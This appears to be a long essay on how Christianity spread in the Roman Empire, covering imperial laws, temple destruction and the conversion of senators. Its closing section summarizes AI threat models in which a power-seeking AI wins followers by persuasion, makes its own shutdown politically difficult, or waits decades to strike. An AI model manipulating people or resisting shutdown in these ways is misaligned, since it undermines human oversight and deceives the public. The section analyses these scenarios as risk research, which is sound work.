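Constantine's later behaviour suggests that he cared more about unity than about the creed of Nicaea. He invited Arius back to court, probably in 327, and let him clear himself. In 335 he told Athanasius, the new bishop of Alexandria, to readmit Arius or lose his post, and later that year he exiled Athanasius to the Rhine frontier. Eusebius of Nicomedia returned to favour and baptized the emperor in 337. Some later emperors rejected the creed, and the dispute lasted for more than fifty years.

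Drake finds it surprising that Constantine worked so hard to unite the bishops. *Unite and submit*, in First Things, summarizes his point that an emperor who wanted to dominate the bishops should have kept them divided. By uniting them, Constantine created a body that could resist him and his successors.

### How much depended on one man

The French historian Paul Veyne argued in *When Our World Became Christian* (2007) that Constantine was decisive in Christianity's rise. He saw the emperor as a sincere believer who chose the faith of a small minority, which might have remained one without him. Stark, by contrast, treated the conversion as a response to growth already under way. Ehrman likewise thinks the church would have continued to grow without Constantine.

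The totals cannot settle the question, because whether growth sped up after 300 depends on whether there were fewer or more than about 1.7 million Christians at that date. But the two sides are partly explaining different things. Stark and Ehrman explain the growth in numbers, and they have a good case that it would have continued without Constantine's conversion, since Galerius gave up persecution in the East before Constantine had any power there. Veyne explains how Christianity became the religion of the state, and growth alone does not give a religion that status. In Persia, for example, Christians survived persecution but remained a minority under kings of another faith.

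An agreement to tolerate Christians did not guarantee their safety. Licinius had agreed to the same terms as Constantine at Milan, but by the early 320s he was forcing Christians to sacrifice again. The churches of the East were safe only after Constantine defeated him.

Heather explains how imperial favour could convert people without much force. According to Brown's review, he considers the Roman state too "rickety" to impose a belief, but able to seduce. Anyone who wanted a post, a tax concession or a favourable judgment needed a patron, who needed a patron of his own, and so on up to the emperor. Once the emperor was Christian, ambitious men had a reason to convert. Brown thinks this account makes ordinary believers seem more passive than they were and leaves out people who acted on visions and inner promptings. He is probably right about monks and missionaries, but the law against rich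 clergymen fits Heather's picture better.

Julian, the last member of Constantine's family to rule, reversed much of Constantine's patronage of the church after becoming sole emperor in November 361. He openly returned to the old gods, reopened temples and restored sacrifice. He took away the clergy's exemption and the grain that Constantine had granted the churches, returned Maiuma to Gaza's control, and barred Christians from teaching classical literature. He also let exiled bishops go home, hoping, according to the historian Ammianus Marcellinus, that their quarrels would weaken the church, a tactic Constantine had chosen not to use.

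Julian's attempt to revive pagan worship had little success. In 362 he went to a shrine near Antioch for the yearly festival of Apollo, expecting processions and cattle for sacrifice. He found a single priest, who had brought a goose from home because the city had provided nothing. Julian died fighting the Persians in June 363, after less than twenty months as sole ruler. His successor Jovian, a Christian, restored the churches' privileges but only a third of their grain allowance, because there was a famine.

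Julian's failure shows that by 361 the church could survive the loss of imperial favour, at least briefly, and that an emperor's example was not enough to revive the old cults in a largely Christian city. It is weaker evidence about Constantine's importance, because a hostile emperor in 312 would have faced a far smaller and poorer church. On Ehrman's growth rates there were about 12 million Christians by 361, four times as many as in 300, and half a century of money and privilege had helped to support them. Julian also had too little time, since even eight years of persecution had not broken the church in the East. Had he lived another thirty years and controlled appointments as Constantine had, many of the men who had followed an earlier emperor into the church might have left it.

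## Laws and force against the old cults, 341 to 529

Constantius II, one of Constantine's sons, made sacrifice a capital crime. His cousin and successor Julian restored it in 361, but Christian emperors went on adding to Constantius's laws until 529. Most of the texts survive in the Theodosian Code, whose editors shortened them and put those about the old gods in one chapter. That chapter has 25 laws, compared with 66 in the chapter on heretics. Pearse (2010), in *Notes on the Theodosian Legal Code (438 AD)*, adds that the laws on heretics are much harsher in tone.

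An emperor usually sent a law to a particular official, often a praetorian prefect, the chief minister for a large group of provinces. The table lists the main laws.

| Date | Addressee | Demand | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 | Madalianus, deputy of the prefects in Italy | Stop sacrificing | Unspecified |
| 19 Feb 356 | None recorded | Do not sacrifice or worship images | Death |
| 1 Dec 356 | Taurus, prefect of Italy | Close the temples and stop sacrificing | Death and confiscation; punishment for governors who do nothing |
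| 27 Feb 380 | The people of Constantinople | Follow the faith of the bishops of Rome and Alexandria | Punishment by God, then by the emperor |
| 21 Dec 381 | Florus, prefect of the East | Do not sacrifice to learn the future | Loss of property |
| 25 May 385 | Cynegius, prefect of the East | Do not read livers and entrails | Torture |
| 24 Feb 391 | Albinus, prefect of the city of Rome | Do not sacrifice or enter temples | Fines for officials who go in to worship |
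| 16 June 391 | Evagrius and Romanus, governor and military commander of Egypt | The same | The same |
| 8 Nov 392 | Rufinus, prefect of the East | Make no offering to any god, even at home | Fine of 25 pounds of gold, loss of house or land, or trial for treason |
| 10 July 399 | Eutychianus, prefect of the East | Demolish rural temples without disturbance | None stated |
| 15 Nov 407 | Curtius, prefect of Italy | Send temple income to the army; remove altars and images that people worship | Fines for negligent judges |
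| 14 Nov 408 | Olympius and Valens, senior palace officials | Exclude religious dissenters from the palace | Loss of post |
| 7 Dec 415 or 416 | Aurelianus, prefect of the East | Bar pagans from imperial service | Exclusion |
| 14 Nov 435 | Isidorus, prefect of the East | Destroy any temples still standing | Death for defying the law |
| 529 | None recorded | Accept instruction and baptism | Confiscation and exile; death for relapsing |

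### Bans on sacrifice, 341 to 392

The law of 341 carries Constantius's name, but it was addressed to Madalianus, who served in Italy. Constantius's brother Constans ruled Italy, so he probably issued the law. Historians disagree about how much the laws of 356 restricted sacrifice. Marie Roux, in *Codex Theodosianus XVI.10.12 (8th November 392 CE)*, thinks Constantius was the first emperor to punish public sacrifice, but that the ban took effect mainly in Constantinople and the eastern cities where he spent his time. Roland Delmaire, whom Roux cites, thinks Constantius forbade sacrifice only inside temples, not at open-air altars.

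Libanius, the professor at Antioch, says that people there could not pray or sacrifice in public for Julian when he rebelled against Constantius. Pearse points out that this may have been because Julian was a rebel, rather than because the laws against pagan worship were being enforced.

The emperors who followed Julian were more tolerant. In 364 Valentinian I and Valens banned only nighttime sacrifices, and in 371 they allowed divination as long as nobody used it to do harm. Public temples were evidently still in use, because in 365 the two emperors threatened to execute any judge who made a Christian serve in one. *Imperial Laws and Letters Involving Religion AD, 364-395* also records an order of 382 that kept one temple open, probably at Edessa in Mesopotamia, so that people could see its art and hold festivals there, but not sacrifice. The laws of 381 and 385 were mainly about divination,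 which emperors feared because people might use it to ask when an emperor would die.

Theodosius I went much further in 391 and 392. His law of November 392 banned even small household rites, such as offering wine to a man's guardian spirit, burning incense to the gods of the storeroom and tying ribbons to a tree. Anyone who burned incense before an image, as Pliny had once made suspected Christians do, forfeited the house or land where he did it. The fine for sacrificing in a temple was 25 pounds of gold, or 1,800 gold coins, more than a labourer could earn in a lifetime.

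Theodosius also threatened town councillors and governors who let offenders go. Roux takes this as a sign that many officials still believed in the gods. Even the prefect of the East, Tatianus, was a pagan. Theodosius replaced him with Rufinus in 392. At first the law applied only in the East, because a rival emperor, Eugenius, held the West until 394.

Roux links these laws to Theodosius's quarrel with Ambrose, the bishop of Milan. In 390 the emperor ordered a massacre at Thessalonica in which 7,000 people died, and Ambrose refused him communion until he had done eight months of penance. The first of the new laws came two months after he returned to communion. This timing suggests a link, but it is most of the evidence for one.

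### The law of 380 and the idea of a state religion

In February 380 Theodosius had ruled the East for only a year, and bishops who rejected the creed of Nicaea held the churches of Constantinople. He told the people of the city that he wanted all his subjects to follow the faith the apostle Peter had given to the Romans, which Damasus of Rome and Peter of Alexandria now professed. This meant believing in a Father, Son and Holy Spirit of equal majesty. Only those who agreed could call themselves Catholic Christians, and the meeting places of those who did not agree did not count as churches.

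Theodosius's purpose in this law was to settle which Christians were orthodox. He wrote of all the peoples under his rule, which taken literally included pagans, but he said nothing about temples or sacrifice and set no penalty that a judge could apply. The introduction to Oregon State University's *The Theodosian Code* says, as many textbooks do, that he declared Christianity the empire's official religion, but that is a modern summary.

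In January 381 Theodosius ordered officials to return the churches to bishops who accepted the creed of Nicaea. In July he named a dozen bishops, including those of Constantinople and Alexandria, and ordered any bishop not in communion with them to give up his church. The African bishops had sent a similar list to Rome in Cyprian's time, but Theodosius used his to decide who held the church buildings.

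Several acts mark the start of a state religion better than the law of 380 does, and the best single date is November 392. Constantine had already given the church money and legal privileges, but he left the old cults most of theirs. The law of November 392 banned their worship entirely, so that in Theodosius's half of the empire only Christians and Jews could still lawfully worship in public. The orders of 408 and 415 or 416 made religion a condition of serving the emperor. Humfress (2016) argues that the editors of the Code arranged the chapters of its last book to display a new imperial ordering of religion, which would make 438 the year the government presented the change as a system.

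### Libanius and the monks

Some Christians attacked temples without waiting for a law. Around 386 Libanius wrote a speech asking Theodosius to protect the temples. He pointed out that the emperor had banned sacrifice but had neither closed the temples nor forbidden incense, yet black-robed monks were attacking the shrines with sticks, stones and iron bars. By his account, the monks claimed to be punishing illegal sacrifices, and he replied that punishment was a matter for the courts.

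Libanius also argued that the attacks did not work. People who converted under pressure were only pretending, he wrote, and in church they prayed to their old gods or to nobody. He thought religion called for persuasion rather than compulsion.

Libanius was pleading a case and seems to have exaggerated the scale of the violence, since archaeologists have found no wave of destruction around Antioch from that time. But a village shrine may have been a small building whose ruin would be hard to date, and Libanius would have gained little by inventing every attack in a speech to an emperor whose officials could check his claims.

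Some of those officials sided with the monks. Cynegius, the prefect of the East, had closed most of Egypt's temples in about 385. In 388, at Callinicum on the Euphrates, monks destroyed a heretical group's church, and other Christians burned a synagogue with their bishop's support. Theodosius ordered the monks beaten and told the bishop to pay for a new synagogue, but dropped the second demand when Ambrose objected. Christians who wanted to attack a temple could reasonably hope that he would give way again.

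### The Serapeum

The Serapeum at Alexandria was the great temple of the god Serapis and one of the most famous in the empire. Its fall is the best-documented attack on a temple. *Religious Violence in Late Antique Egypt Reconsidered* (Dijkstra, 2018) compares the five main accounts, all written within little more than fifty years of the event.

| Author | Date of writing | Order of events | What the emperor ordered |
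|---|---|---|---|
| Eunapius, a pagan | 399 | Bishop and officials attack the temple | No order mentioned |
| Rufinus | 401–402 | Riot, emperor's reply, destruction | Remove the "cause of the trouble" and do not avenge the Christian dead |
| Socrates | 439–443 | Edict, destruction, riot | The bishop may destroy the city's temples |
| Sozomen | 440s | Riot, emperor's order, destruction | Destroy all the temples of Alexandria |
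| Theodoret | 440s | Edict, destruction | Destroy temples everywhere |

The later Christian authors credit Theodosius with more sweeping orders than Rufinus does. Dijkstra rejects Socrates's version because emperors before 435 did not aim to destroy temples and would not have given a bishop such powers. The first reason is overstated, since Arcadius ordered the demolition of rural temples in 399, but the second is sound. Roux reads the law of June 391 as evidence that Theodosius had sent officials to destroy the Serapeum, while Dijkstra finds in it only a ban on sacrifice and on entering temples.

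Dijkstra therefore follows Rufinus's order of events. Christians began to reuse an abandoned temple, and riots broke out. The fighting soon centred on the Serapeum. The governor, Evagrius, and the military commander, Romanus, intervened, and Theodosius replied to the news, probably with a neutral instruction to end the disorder. The Christians, under their bishop Theophilus, then attacked the Serapeum. Rufinus says that a blow broke the statue of Serapis, and Theodoret adds that mice ran out of it.

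Pagans killed people too. Socrates had studied in Constantinople under two teachers who had fled Alexandria after the riot, and he says that one of them, Helladius, boasted of killing nine men.

The attack happened between 16 June 391 and 8 April 392. Evagrius had left office by the second date. The German historian Johannes Hahn argued for 392 because an illustrated chronicle on papyrus lists the attack under that year. He thought the chronicle dated from shortly after 412, but Dijkstra and Richard Burgess have since shown that it comes from the later sixth century and that its other entries are full of mistakes.

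Nobody knows how much of the building the attackers destroyed. Its colonnade was still standing after the Arab conquest in the seventh century, so people probably dismantled the temple slowly once its cult had ended. Excavators have found a church west of the site but no new building inside the precinct, which contradicts Sozomen's statement that Christians built a church there.

The destruction of the Serapeum shows that a crowd with official backing could end a major cult within months. It is a poor guide to what happened elsewhere, because Alexandria was one of the largest cities in the empire and had a long history of riots. Hahn attributes the city's religious violence largely to social and political tensions.

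### How many temples Christians destroyed

Historians long treated the destruction of the Serapeum as typical. The Byzantinist Alexander Vasiliev, in a passage on the Ellopos website, describes mobs demolishing temples and quotes another historian who called the law of 392 the "funeral song of paganism". In 1939 Friedrich Deichmann collected 89 examples of temples that became churches, and concluded that temples were widely attacked and converted in the fourth and fifth centuries.

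Deichmann's total of 89 is small for an empire with about 2,000 cities. Even if each city had only one temple, it would be less than 5% of them. Archaeologists have certainly missed some conversions, but a conversion is not evidence of violence. The Pantheon in Rome, for example, became a church only in 609. History News Network's *Were Pagan Temples All Smashed Or Just Converted Into Christian Ones?* reports a study of Rome by Feyo Schuddeboom, which suggests that the change there was fairly peaceful.

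Archaeologists have since examined most parts of the empire region by region. According to Alice Christ's 2013 review of *The Archaeology of Late Antique “Paganism”*, the book's editor, Luke Lavan, used these studies to call for a new account of how the temples ended. Dijkstra says the evidence shows "overwhelmingly" that both destruction and reuse as churches were exceptional. *The Destruction and Conversion of Ancient Temples* (Pagoulatos 1994) says that Christians either destroyed pagan monuments or converted them. The newer work suggests that many temples were neither destroyed nor converted, but fell out of use.

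Shenoute, an abbot in southern Egypt who died around 465, had a reputation for burning one temple after another. Dijkstra reports that Shenoute's own writings contain only one secure case, at Atripe, where the temple had probably closed already and most of the building survived. Shenoute also broke into the house of a rich pagan called Gessios at night and threw his statues into the Nile. The raid caused such anger that Shenoute had to defend himself in an open letter.

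The historian Procopius says that Justinian had the temple of Isis at Philae, on Egypt's southern frontier, destroyed in the 530s, but it is among the best-preserved temples in Egypt. Its priests left 35 inscriptions in Greek and Egyptian script. These show the cult shrinking from the early fourth century, and the last dates from 456 or 457. Philae probably had a bishop from about 330, so Christians and worshippers of Isis lived side by side on the small island for more than a century. Justinian's men probably closed a temple that was already out of use.

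Archaeologists cannot tell from the state of the buildings how much force Christians used. A governor could lock a temple and remove its statue against the worshippers' will without leaving recognizable traces of violence. Stoehr (2018), in *The End of Pagan Temples in Roman Palestine*, studies buildings partly because nobody can count people's inner beliefs.

The repetition of the laws, which historians who play down their effect also cite, is weaker evidence than it looks because some repeats extended a ban to a new region. Theodosius wrote to Rome in February 391, to Egypt in June and to the prefect of the East the next year. The threats against officials are better evidence of weak enforcement. In 395 Arcadius and Honorius threatened their own staff with death for ignoring the ban on sacrifice. Roux notes that people may still have been sacrificing at Gaza and at Mamre in Palestine in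 the early fifth century.

### Money, careers and compulsory baptism

Unlike the early churches, temples had depended on public money and the income of their estates. In 382 Gratian stopped paying for several of Rome's priesthoods and removed the Altar of Victory from the Senate house. According to *Imperial Laws and Letters Involving Religion, AD 395-431*, Arcadius and Honorius abolished the remaining privileges of pagan priests in 396. In 407 temple income went to the army. The emperors were less hostile to public entertainments. In August 399 they told the governor of Africa to allow the traditional festivals and banquets as long as nobody sacrificed, and to protect temples that no longer contained forbidden objects.

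Honorius had trouble enforcing his order of 408 against dissenters at court. The pagan historian Zosimus says that a general named Generidus refused to serve while it stood, even with an exemption for himself, and that Honorius withdrew it. The later ban of 415 or 416 applied to pagans in imperial service generally. In 423 Theodosius II referred to the remaining pagans but said he believed there were none. Two months later he reduced the penalty for sacrifice from death to exile and confiscation, which suggests that some pagans did remain.

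Justinian, who became emperor in 527, was the first to make baptism compulsory for pagans. His law required unbaptized people to go to church with their wives, children and households for instruction and baptism, or lose their property and go into exile. It also barred pagans from teaching and imposed the death penalty on anyone who sacrificed after baptism. The law is undated, but Corcoran (2009), in *Anastasius, Justinian, and the Pagans*, places it in late summer or autumn 529 and accepts the traditional link with the end of philosophy teaching at Athens.

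Holmes says in *The Age of Justinian and Theodora* (1912) that Justinian gave people three months to comply, dismissed several high officials and sent investigators through the provinces. Many people conformed out of fear, while others fled or killed themselves. Procopius accuses Justinian of wanting the victims' property (*Procopius of Caesarea, Anecdota XI, 13-31*). Procopius hated the emperor, but his report that some of the new Christians were soon caught pouring libations to the gods (translated in Soldatos's *Justinian ‘The Great’*) matches what Libanius had said about forced converts.

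Unlike Decius, Justinian had congregations everywhere to receive the people he compelled.

### What was left for force to do

By Ehrman's growth rates, about 24 million people, or 41% of the empire, were Christian when Theodosius issued the law of 392. Bans on all pagan worship came too late to explain those conversions, although patronage and the earlier laws may have helped. But some 36 million people, more than half the empire, were still not Christian.

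There is little sign that the laws sped up conversion. The logistic curve that starts from 1,000 Christians in 40 and reaches half the population in 400 would leave only about 2% of people outside the church by 529, even without force. Yet Greatrex (2005) says in *Paganism in the sixth century* that pagans were still a "sizeable minority" of the eastern empire in the sixth century. If that means even 5 or 10%, conversion was slower than the curve predicts. The comparison is rough, because the curve describes the whole empire and by the sixth century only the East remained. The pagans who were left may also have been the hardest to reach.

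The kinds of pressure probably had very different effects. Loss of public funding affected every city and began early. In 362, thirty years before the general ban on sacrifice, Julian found only a priest and a goose at the festival of Apollo. The ban ended the public ceremonies in which whole towns had honoured their gods, but officials could seldom see what families did at home. Career incentives directly affected few people. The late Roman government had perhaps 30,000 salaried posts, so even with families of five, the holders and their families made up about 150,000 people, or a quarter of 1% of the empire's population. The incentives had a wider influence, however, because landowners and officials had tenants, clients and slaves who might follow them. Mob violence affected the fewest places, but a famous attack like the one on the Serapeum could frighten worshippers in towns where no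 temple had been attacked.

The older view is therefore right that force did a great deal to end public worship of the gods, but it explains less convincingly how most of the remaining pagans became Christians. In the 540s, a century and a half after Theodosius had forbidden people to tie ribbons to trees, John of Ephesus went to preach in the mountains of western Asia Minor with Justinian's support. Holmes reports that John baptized 70,000 people there, and that they needed new churches and monasteries.

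## The slow conversion of Rome's senators

Unlike the villagers whom John of Ephesus baptized, who left no records of their own, Rome's senators left letters, speeches, tombs and inscriptions listing the offices they had held. Brown (1961) wrote in *Aspects of the Christianization of the Roman Aristocracy* that perhaps the most significant thing about the end of paganism in Rome is that historians know about it, largely because senators were at the centre of it.

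Senators also had more to lose by converting than almost anyone else. The same men who governed provinces held the priesthoods of the state cults and paid for the games that honoured the gods, so a senator who gave up the gods lost some of his standing among his peers. Senators were among the richest landowners in the empire, and they had enough money and connections to ignore an emperor's hints that they should convert.

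### Salzman's 414 aristocrats

By the fourth century, senatorial rank extended well beyond the members of the Senate in Rome. Emperors gave it to provincials, palace officials and generals, whose children inherited it. *The Making of a Christian Aristocracy* (Salzman, 2002) contains short biographies of 414 people of this rank who lived or held high office in the western empire between 284 and 423. Salzman included only people whose religion is certain or nearly so, and did not assess how devout they were. Of the 315 men and 99 women, 230 were Christians and 166 were pagans. Another 14 had converted to Christianity and four had left it.

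At least 36,000 people held the rank in those years, so the database covers little more than one in 90 of them. The people in it are also not a random sample, and Salzman says they cannot support statistical inference. The table uses her figures for the 190 men whose highest office she could date, with converts counted under their new religion.

| Date of highest office | Pagans | Christians | Christian share |
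|---|---|---|---|
| 284–324 | 20 | 2 | 9% |
| 337–361 | 19 | 13 | 41% |
| 361–367 | 18 | 1 | 5% |
| 367–383 | 8 | 21 | 72% |
| 383–392 | 9 | 6 | 40% |
| 392–423 | 21 | 52 | 71% |

Salzman concludes that the balance shifted toward Christians under Gratian, who became co-emperor in 367. The date is somewhat uncertain. Gratian's father, Valentinian I, was the senior emperor for the first eight years of that period and, by her own account, made little effort to convert anyone. Pagans were also ahead again in the next decade, and a lasting Christian majority appears only after 392. Christians preserved most of the surviving texts, so the figures probably overstate their share throughout.

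The share of Christians varied widely with the men's careers and home regions. Of the 26 men who rose through the palace bureaucracy, 18 were Christian, compared with only 49 of the 135 who followed the traditional path of city magistracies and provincial governorships. Palace officials also converted earlier. Among men who reached their highest office under Constantine's sons, all four palace officials were Christian, compared with 7 of the 22 in the traditional career. Of men whose families came from Gaul, where emperors often lived, 71% were Christian, compared with 39% of those from Italy.

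In a review of *The Making of a Christian Aristocracy*, Humphries objects that 414 people are a tiny group and that many of the conclusions depend on even smaller ones. The four palace officials are one such group. The pattern is still believable because it fits Heather's account of how patronage won converts.

### Barnes and the choice of sample

Barnes (1995), in *Statistics and the Conversion of the Roman Aristocracy*, argued for a much earlier and faster change. Brown had dated the start of a "drift into a respectable Christianity" to the reign of Constantius II, but Barnes thought it was well under way in Constantine's reign. He based this on the religion of men who held the highest posts, such as consuls, prefects and proconsuls.

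Much of this evidence came from Raban von Haehling, the German historian whose list of office-holders Turchin had compared with his logistic curve. According to Noethlichs (1989), von Haehling himself found a narrow Christian majority among high officials under Constantius II, mainly in the East. Barnes pointed out that the total of 757 "office-holders" was a count of posts, so a man who held three was counted three times. Von Haehling also thought he knew 70% of the proconsuls of Asia between 324 and 450, but Barnes put the figure at less than 40%. With so many names missing, a few more could reverse a narrow majority.

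Most of the disagreement between Barnes and Salzman comes from whom they counted. Barnes counted consuls and prefects, who were chosen by emperors, and some of the posts he used were in the East. Salzman counted only westerners and included men who never rose high, 17 of them known only as holders of religious office. Even in Salzman's data, between 337 and 361, Christians were 12 of the 23 men whose careers peaked in one of the top posts, but only 12 of the 31 who were starting their careers.

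The years from 361 to 367 show how much such lists depend on the emperor. Only one of the 19 men who reached their highest office in those years was a Christian. The western aristocracy surely did not leave Christianity in 361 and return to it in 367. The emperor Julian preferred pagans, and his immediate successors did not reverse this at once.

However, Salzman's table provides no evidence against Barnes for the years 324 to 337, because it includes nobody who held their highest office in that period. Her separate count of first appointments in those years has six Christians and six pagans.

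### The Altar of Victory

Senators had traditionally burned incense and sworn oaths at an altar in the Senate house, in front of a statue of the goddess Victory. Constantius II removed the altar in 357, but it was later put back. Gratian removed it again in 382 but left the statue. He also cut off public money for pagan rites, confiscated the property that people had left in their wills to maintain them, and ended the priests' exemption from compulsory public duties. Pagan senators sent a delegation to his court at Milan, but he refused to see it.

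After Gratian's death, the senators tried again to have the altar of Victory restored. In 384 Symmachus, the prefect of the city and a pagan priest, petitioned the new western emperor, Valentinian II, who was about 13. He asked where senators would now swear loyalty to the emperor's laws, and said that the altar "binds the friendship of all". He blamed a recent famine on the loss of the priests' income. He imagined Rome as an old woman begging to keep the rites she had grown up with, and argued that nobody could reach so great a mystery by only one road.

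Ambrose, the bishop of Milan, wrote to the emperor before he had even seen the petition. He warned that if Valentinian granted it, the emperor could come to church but would find no priest there, or one who would resist him. In a second letter he answered Symmachus point by point. Soldiers had won Rome's victories, he wrote, and Hannibal had worshipped the same gods as the Romans he defeated. He argued that Christians had grown in number under persecution, while the old priesthoods apparently couldn't survive without a subsidy. He challenged the pagans to count the captives their temples had ransomed and the poor they had fed.

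Valentinian refused the petition, and later requests to him and to Theodosius also failed.

Historians have used the exchange to estimate how many senators were Christian. Ambrose claimed that Christians were a majority in the Senate, and that a great many of them had signed a statement disowning the protest of 382. John Matthews accepted the claim because Symmachus did not contradict it. But Symmachus had already sent his petition when Ambrose wrote, so his silence is weak evidence. Symmachus also said that he spoke for the Senate. Neil McLynn, who has studied Ambrose's career, is extremely sceptical of the bishop's numbers. Both men could have been telling the truth if many Christian senators stayed away from the meeting.

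### The battle of the Frigidus

Valentinian II died in 392, and his Frankish general Arbogast made a court official named Eugenius emperor. Theodosius refused to recognize Eugenius and defeated him in September 394 at the river Frigidus, in modern Slovenia. Historians long described the battle as the last stand of a pagan party in the Senate.

The case for this view starts with Eugenius himself, a Christian who restored the Altar of Victory and provided money for pagan ceremonies, according to Salzman. Ambrose's letter to Eugenius gives a more qualified account, in which Eugenius turned the senators down twice and then gave the money to leading pagans personally. Eugenius's prefect in Italy was Nicomachus Flavianus, a pagan senator and friend of Symmachus. The Christian historian Rufinus, writing less than ten years later, says that Flavianus foretold victory from the entrails of sacrificed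 animals and chose to die when the prophecy failed. Augustine mentions statues of Jupiter that Eugenius's side set up in the Alps, and an inscription from Ostia records the restoration of a temple of Hercules under Eugenius. Theodosius banned all sacrifice shortly after Eugenius took power, so pagans had a reason to back a rival.

Alan Cameron, a British classicist, argued in *The Last Pagans of Rome* (2011) that no such party existed. Eugenius had first sought Theodosius's recognition and went to war only when he didn't get it. The stories of a religious war come from Christian writers, who could present a civil war between two Christian emperors more favourably if one side was fighting for Jupiter. Earlier scholars had also relied on Macrobius's *Saturnalia*, a dialogue in which Symmachus, Flavianus and the pagan senator Praetextatus discuss Virgil and Roman religion. They took it as a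 portrait of the party by someone who knew it, but Cameron dated it to about 430 and thought Macrobius was a Christian. He also showed that Christian nobles copied and corrected classical texts as eagerly as pagans, so an interest in Virgil was not a form of resistance.

In a 1993 book with Jacqueline Long, which Barnes quotes, Cameron wrote that Rome's aristocracy remained "substantially pagan into the late fourth century". But he argued that these men did not organize to defend their gods. The aftermath of the battle supports him. Flavianus is the only pagan senator known to have killed himself, and as prefect of a defeated usurper he had reasons for suicide that had nothing to do with religion. Theodosius pardoned the others. Cameron's argument is weaker against individual religious motives than against an organized pagan party. Flavianus may well have hoped that Eugenius would be kinder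 to the old cults, whether or not anyone else joined him for that reason.

Two later writers say that Theodosius went to Rome after the battle and urged the Senate to give up the old gods. The Christian poet Prudentius writes that the senators voted freely for Christ, while the pagan historian Zosimus says that not one of them obeyed. Many historians doubt that the visit took place.

### Appointments, families and taste

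During Gratian's reign, Symmachus remarked that some men now stayed away from the pagan altars to further their careers. But emperors could not fill every post with Christians, because they relied on recommendations from powerful aristocrats, many of them pagan, and needed men whom the local elite would obey. Pagans held the prefecture of Italy almost without exception until 368. When supporters of two rival bishops fought in the streets of Rome, the pagan prefect Praetextatus restored order. According to StrategyPage's *Christian Emperors and Roman Elites in Late Antiquity*, the historian Rita Lizzi Testa finds that Constantine kept good relations with Rome's pagan nobles and went on appointing them.

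Senators also put pressure on one another. Augustine says that Marius Victorinus, a famous teacher of rhetoric in Rome, hesitated to declare his faith publicly in the 350s because he feared offending his powerful pagan friends.

Salzman's figures give little support to the view, held by many historians following Brown, that Christian wives and mothers gradually converted their families. Although 85 of her 99 women were Christian, pagan women rarely put up inscriptions, and more than half of the Christian women appear only in texts, many of them in the letters of Jerome, who wrote to women he was encouraging to live as ascetics. Women did not convert earlier than men. Of the Christians whose early adulthood she could date, about a quarter of each sex were young adults before 367. Of the 90 people whose spouse's religion she knew, only eight were in mixed marriages, and she found only one clear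 case of a pagan who converted after marrying a Christian.

Turcius Apronianus, whose family had held high office in Rome for a century, remained a pagan until about 400, when his wife's aunt, the ascetic Melania the Elder, converted him. One Turcius was prefect of the city in 339, and his two sons were priests of the state cults. Another member of the family, Turcius Secundus, married a Christian named Proiecta. Their silver wedding casket shows Venus grooming herself, with an inscription wishing that the couple may live in Christ. Salzman places the marriage shortly before 385, while the art historian Kathleen Shelton dated the casket to between 330 and 370.

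Children leaving their parents' religion may have mattered more than marriage. In Salzman's table of parents and children, the child had left the parent's religion in five of the 25 pairs with a pagan parent and four of the 62 with a Christian one. These numbers are very small, and some children may appear twice, once under each parent. But if 95% of senators had been pagan in 312 and these rates had held, the pagan share would have fallen to 76% after one generation, 63% after two and 52% after three, or around 400. Adult converts would have made pagans a minority sooner.

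The law also punished Christians who turned to pagan worship. *Imperial Laws and Letters Involving Religion AD, 364-395* records that from 381 they could not make a valid will, a severe penalty for landowning families. Pagans who had never been Christian kept that right.

Meanwhile bishops came to ask less of senators. They seldom dwelt on equality when they preached to the rich. Salzman shows that they adopted aristocratic ideas of honour, friendship and noble birth, and told their listeners that faith would make them nobler still. Most Christian senators went on seeking office. When Paulinus, a former governor of Campania, gave up his career to live as an ascetic, Ambrose predicted that other nobles would be shocked. A calendar made in 354 for a rich Christian in Rome lists the festivals of the old gods as well as the city's bishops. Jerome says that Praetextatus used to tell the bishop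 of Rome as a joke, "Make me bishop of Rome and I will be a Christian at once."

A 2002 review of *The Making of a Christian Aristocracy* in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review objects to dividing aristocrats into pagans and Christians, because Christians invented the division and forced others to choose. The criticism applies more to the start of the fourth century than to its end, by which time laws on wills and sacrifice had given the choice legal consequences.

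### Senators and Egyptian villagers

Western senators probably did not have a Christian majority until some time between 370 and 400, a generation or more after Egypt, which had one by about 350. But almost no senators were Christian in 312, when a fifth or more of Egyptians already were. Once emperors were Christian, senators converted at least as fast as Egyptians. If 9% of senators were Christian in 312, as in Salzman's earliest group, and half were by 380, the Christian share grew by about 28% per decade. If only 2% were Christian in 312, it grew by about 60% per decade. The rate in Egypt was 15 to 28%.

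## Comparisons with persuasion by AI

Some writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether a highly capable AI system could gain power as a religion does, by persuading people instead of using force. Early Christianity is a useful test of this idea because it grew for nearly three centuries without a friendly ruler and for another century with one.

### Who makes the comparison

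The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power could get it by helping ambitious people to rise, and would only need to be somewhat more persuasive than a human. The essay describes religion as one way to gather followers, but says converts are hard to win because adults already hold competing ideas. Most religions therefore grow through high birth rates, military conquest or "adoption as in early Christianity", according to the essay. It doesn't specify whether "adoption" means the conversion of individuals or Constantine's support for the church.

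The same author expects an AI to find converts more easily, since "a god that actually responds to prayers is a far, far easier sell". But Romans already had gods who answered them, such as the snake god Glycon. People consulted these gods while still worshipping others, so answers alone were not enough to convert them.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, another online essay, describes a slower route, in which an AI can shape people's beliefs but would risk being shut down if it tried to seize physical infrastructure. The AI first builds a popular movement, with followers ranging from true believers to opportunists, until shutting the AI down becomes politically difficult. The author is very uncertain about the scenario, which requires AI to stay at this middle level of ability for a long time and one system to be far ahead of the rest. The author scores the present situation at 2 out of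 10 on the second condition.

Katja Grace's *Partial value takeover without world takeover* describes a milder possibility. Grace, who researches the future of AI, points out that people with unusual values usually promote them by writing and talking, not by hiding until they can rule the world. An AI that talks to billions of people could do the same, for instance by taking its values for granted in conversation. People would notice this more easily than hidden aims, but human values might also change a great deal before any AI was close to taking over.

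In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggests that an AI that does not age could be patient. Over decades, people would come to depend on it for infrastructure, security and important decisions, until they could no longer resist.

The Roman case could support any of three conclusions about persuasion by AI. It may be a model of how to gain influence without force, or evidence that gaining influence this way takes centuries. Or persuasion may have won over only a minority, and the rest of Christianity's growth may have been due to a converted ruler.

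### Influence without force

Christianity grew without the help of any army or government until 312, by which time between 3 and 10% of the empire's people had joined. This fits Grace's argument well, since Christians had spread their values to millions of people while controlling very little.

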